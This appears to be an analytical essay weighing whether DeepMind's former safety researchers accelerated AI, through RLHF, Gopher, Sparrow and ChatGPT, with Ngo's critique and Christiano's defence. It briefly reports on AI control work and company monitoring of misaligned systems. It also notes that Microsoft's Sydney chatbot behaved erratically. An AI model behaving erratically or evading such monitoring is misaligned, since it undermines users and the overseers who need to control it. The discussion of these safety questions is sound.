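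2. What they then did was mostly engineering. They got RLHF to work in toy worlds and later on language models. Ngo sees little in this that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently.
3. Amodei used alignment to justify building larger models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Irving supported this inside OpenAI and Christiano opposed it.
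4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, combined the two lines of work and drew many billions of dollars into AI.
5. The better oversight methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never came.

ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a project to let OpenAI's models browse the internet. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo remembers WebGPT's leader, John Schulman, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him.

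The fifth step is a little too strong, because Ngo himself says debate has produced substantive theoretical results, though he has seen no major insight in them. Irving got some of those results at DeepMind.

Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can work that out reliably. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they set out to do, a tendency he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have great power. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* had already argued that ordinary kinds of failure explain most of the cases. Either way, DeepMind's credit depends on the effects of the alumni's work, because whether researchers are sincere or fooling themselves doesn't determine whether they do good or harm.

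### The evidence about DeepMind

Ngo's main example is Irving, who pushed DeepMind into language models with Gopher and then led Sparrow. The Sparrow paper presented the work as alignment research, but Ngo says Sparrow was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. He quotes Hassabis as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is good evidence that a safety project improved DeepMind's products, but weaker evidence that the project sped up the whole field, since OpenAI released the chatbot that set off the rush.

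Ngo also recalls people arguing that it would be good to speed up work on language models because they were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning, DeepMind's usual approach. He doubts these people were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. I think this is weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggests.

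Someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world, and still see little danger in using human judgements to adjust a model already trained on text.

Legg is Ngo's other example, because he founded the "danger team" alongside the safety team. For a while that team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would develop intelligence by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia, so it probably didn't speed up AI much.

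DeepMind's share of any blame depends partly on the order of events. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano recalls that Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to train language models on human feedback. Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike took it over when Christiano left in early 2021, by which time the method seemed ready for use in products. Irving had therefore begun this work before DeepMind hired him, and Leike inherited it after leaving DeepMind. If OpenAI would have built InstructGPT anyway, DeepMind deserves little credit for it and equally little blame. That reasoning doesn't apply to Gopher and Sparrow, because DeepMind paid for them and its own junior researchers learned from them.

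### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano still stands behind his work on training AI with human judgements. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this would be too expensive, so they took no interest in the deeper ways it might fail. Showing that it worked gave them a reason to study those failures. He also argues that debate and recursive reward modelling need a system that can learn from a slow, costly judge, and that if alignment researchers avoided everything that made AI useful, they would have no practice in turning ideas into working systems.

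He thought the downside was small. He believed RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' earnings, because imitation worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano also argued that holding back could backfire. If researchers leave an easy improvement unused, money and computer chips pile up, and progress is more sudden when somebody makes it. People call this an overhang. He would rather that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that has spent less has more room to leap ahead by spending more.

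Ngo replies that this reasoning can excuse speeding up almost anything, as long as one assumes that something else will slow progress later. Companies have since invested heavily in chips, so the supposed limit on hardware looks doubtful. One commenter defended the argument on the grounds that if a given level of capability arrives earlier, fewer chips exist at that point, so the next steps take longer. Another answered that AI might start improving its own software before the spare computing power ran out, in which case using it up early would have achieved little. The overhang arguments are the weakest part of the defence, and even Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of Christiano's case, called them "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

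### Would ChatGPT have arrived without RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed Christiano's estimate of the harm in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, made it easy to try, and released it when few people knew how good language models already were. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

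Several comparisons bear on this, none of them clean:

| Comparison | Apparent result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and a model trained only by imitation | people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time | OpenAI trained InstructGPT to please similar judges |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and text-davinci-002, without it | a real but modest improvement, according to Christiano | the older model had also learned from outputs that people rated highly, and the newer one may have had different training data |
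| ChatGPT and Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Sydney behaved erratically | that Sydney lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess |
| Character.AI's role-playing chatbots | users were impressed | the company may have used RLHF too |

Ngo also relies on the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to one over 100 times its size. He says the larger model had already had supervised training, but Ouyang and colleagues reported this result for the original GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that InstructGPT had probably also adapted to its particular judges. When a commenter pressed him on this, he conceded that correcting for this adaptation might bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

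Habryka considered Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. If the guess that Sydney was trained without RLHF is right, a company could launch a chatbot without it but might regret doing so.

Christiano's "very similar" and Habryka's "only difference" therefore both seem too strong. RLHF made chatbots noticeably better and easier to control, but free access and a conversational format would have attracted many people anyway. Christiano expected the public to discover how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too, so the delay without RLHF might have been longer, but it would probably still have been a matter of months.

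Someone else might also have developed RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that Schulman's team would obviously have done it, or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. He also said that Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities laboratory to have built its own RLHF system. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving, who led that project, belonged to the same small group. This supports Ngo's complaint that the "someone else" who would have done the work anyway was usually another person worried about AI.

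According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

### How much time was at stake?

Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about the cause of the effect than about its size. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He put total AI investment in 2023 at roughly $200–500 billion, so this was 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate and guessed it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He thought not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

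Habryka thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks becomes three to ten. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

These guesses date from early 2023. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of that boom, an estimate in weeks is too low. But Leike was one of many people behind ChatGPT, and he had many influences besides DeepMind. By training him, DeepMind probably sped up AI by days at most, unless ChatGPT mattered far more than either man thought.

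### What alignment gained in return

Marks told Ngo that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to rethink his own career if those choices had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown this. Many of the faults that customers notice in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will also help sell those products.

He also thought things could have gone worse. AI systems as capable as today's could have done much more damage if they had been less inclined to hold back. They might not have reasoned in text that people can read, or might have been useless for tasks with no clear right answer. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they would have struggled to tell whether the debating itself helped.

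Ngo replied that much of this was luck. He also distrusts any estimate of what would otherwise have happened, including those that would favour his side, which is why he emphasises self-deception so much.

A commenter whom Ngo calls Tom suggested judging the researchers by their narrower aim of advancing alignment more than capabilities, and found it plausible that they had failed. He thought that if everyone concerned about safety had refused to work on capabilities, alignment would probably be further along at today's level of capability. Most of Anthropic's staff might then be doing alignment research, instead of about 90% of them working on capabilities. Another commenter objected that Tom was comparing the researchers with the best they could have done, and that they had probably helped compared with doing nothing.

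Even severe critics of AI companies didn't clearly foresee the harm from RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries because the researchers measured how far they could optimize a model against a learned reward before the results got worse. Ngo called the praise surprising, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

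His criticism also applies to only some of the alumni. Krakovna's penalties for side effects and Everitt's diagrams of incentives may not have made today's systems much safer, but they didn't help companies sell chatbots, so they are poor examples of safety research accelerating AI development.

### Why people left DeepMind

Only Irving and Ngo are known to have explained publicly why they left. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work at AI companies also speeds up AI. He believed the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo quotes this passage in *What just happened?*, and it shows that Irving had some of Ngo's worry more than two years before Ngo's essay. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving adds that safety research was moving too slowly, that coordination between AI developers and society had too few resources,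 and that governments had a huge part to play.

Ngo, who had felt alienated from his work at DeepMind, left to do conceptual research. He told commenters that he deserves more credit for this move than for leaving OpenAI, because he had less money and prestige when he left DeepMind.

Neither Leike nor Ortega is known to have publicly explained why he left DeepMind. Leike's 2024 criticism was about OpenAI, so it doesn't explain his departure from DeepMind three years earlier.

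DeepMind may have made poor use of the people who left, though these accounts don't show that it drove them out by neglecting safety. A commenter who worked in its communications and policy department from 2018 recalled that the department told researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction, and then to turn the conversation to health or climate. The commenter blamed middle managers, not the company's leaders, and said it took months of internal lobbying to relax the rule. The early work of Leike and Krakovna helped, as did the arrival of Irving, Shah and Dafoe.

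Losing Leike and Irving can't have been good for the team, but DeepMind still had Krakovna and Shah.

### One strong team or several?

Hassabis originally hoped to manage the risks of AI by bringing the best developers together in one team, according to *Book review*. People sometimes compared the idea to the Manhattan Project. If only one organisation had been building AGI, it would have made sense for the best safety researchers to work there. But OpenAI was already a rival when DeepMind hired Leike, and DeepMind's safety team in London couldn't check the models OpenAI was training in San Francisco.

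Spreading out can also produce a wider range of ideas. Suppose five approaches to alignment each have a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 41% if they succeed or fail independently, but it may be little better than 10% if they all depend on the same assumption. Irving says in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent organisations might find the strategies that work.

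Researchers who move between companies do little to widen that range. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all trained chatbots with RLHF, partly because the same people carried the method from one to another. Leike's moves gave OpenAI and Anthropic an experienced leader, but he was committed to methods that both companies already used.

Irving's move to government probably added more. Within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises AI companies made in 2024. He also helped start a team on safety cases. The institute began experimenting with AI control, or ways to limit the damage a misaligned system can do, when no developer had such protections in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving doesn't claim the institute caused this, and as its former chief scientist he isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

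Marks gave similar advice, although he works at Anthropic. He thinks people who want to improve the world should rarely choose to speed up their favourite AI company. He lists the UK institute, several independent research groups and safety teams at AI companies among the better options. He also finds it plausible that some members of company safety teams should leave for the independent groups.

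When researchers spread out across small organisations, they duplicate work, and nobody sets priorities for the whole field. One commenter under Ngo's essay imagined merging about ten of these organisations, including METR, MATS and Resolution, under a single boss, but wasn't sure this would be better. The case for dispersal is fairly good for DeepMind alumni who went somewhere that did different work or had different powers, but weaker for those who went to another company to do much the same thing.

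### Was training people for the field an aim?

DeepMind doesn't seem to have ever publicly presented this as an aim of the safety team. The team's 2018 blog post was about technical problems, and Leike's career advice that year was for people who wanted to work at DeepMind. The team took interns and released its gridworlds for anyone to use, but many research groups do both without intending to train researchers for their competitors. Hassabis's hope for a single team also suggests that this wasn't an aim. The former communications employee recalled a general distrust of other laboratories, and thought that sharing it was better for one's status than proposing to work with them.

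Private plans may have differed. Legg had worried about AGI for years and might have been glad to see good researchers spread through the field, but he isn't known to have said so.

DeepMind can deserve counterfactual credit for a benefit it didn't intend, just as it can deserve blame for speeding up a race it hoped to avoid. Its intentions matter more for predicting what it will do next. A company that set out to train people for the whole field would accept losing some of its best researchers. DeepMind has given no sign that it would, so it may try harder to keep future researchers like Leike and Irving.
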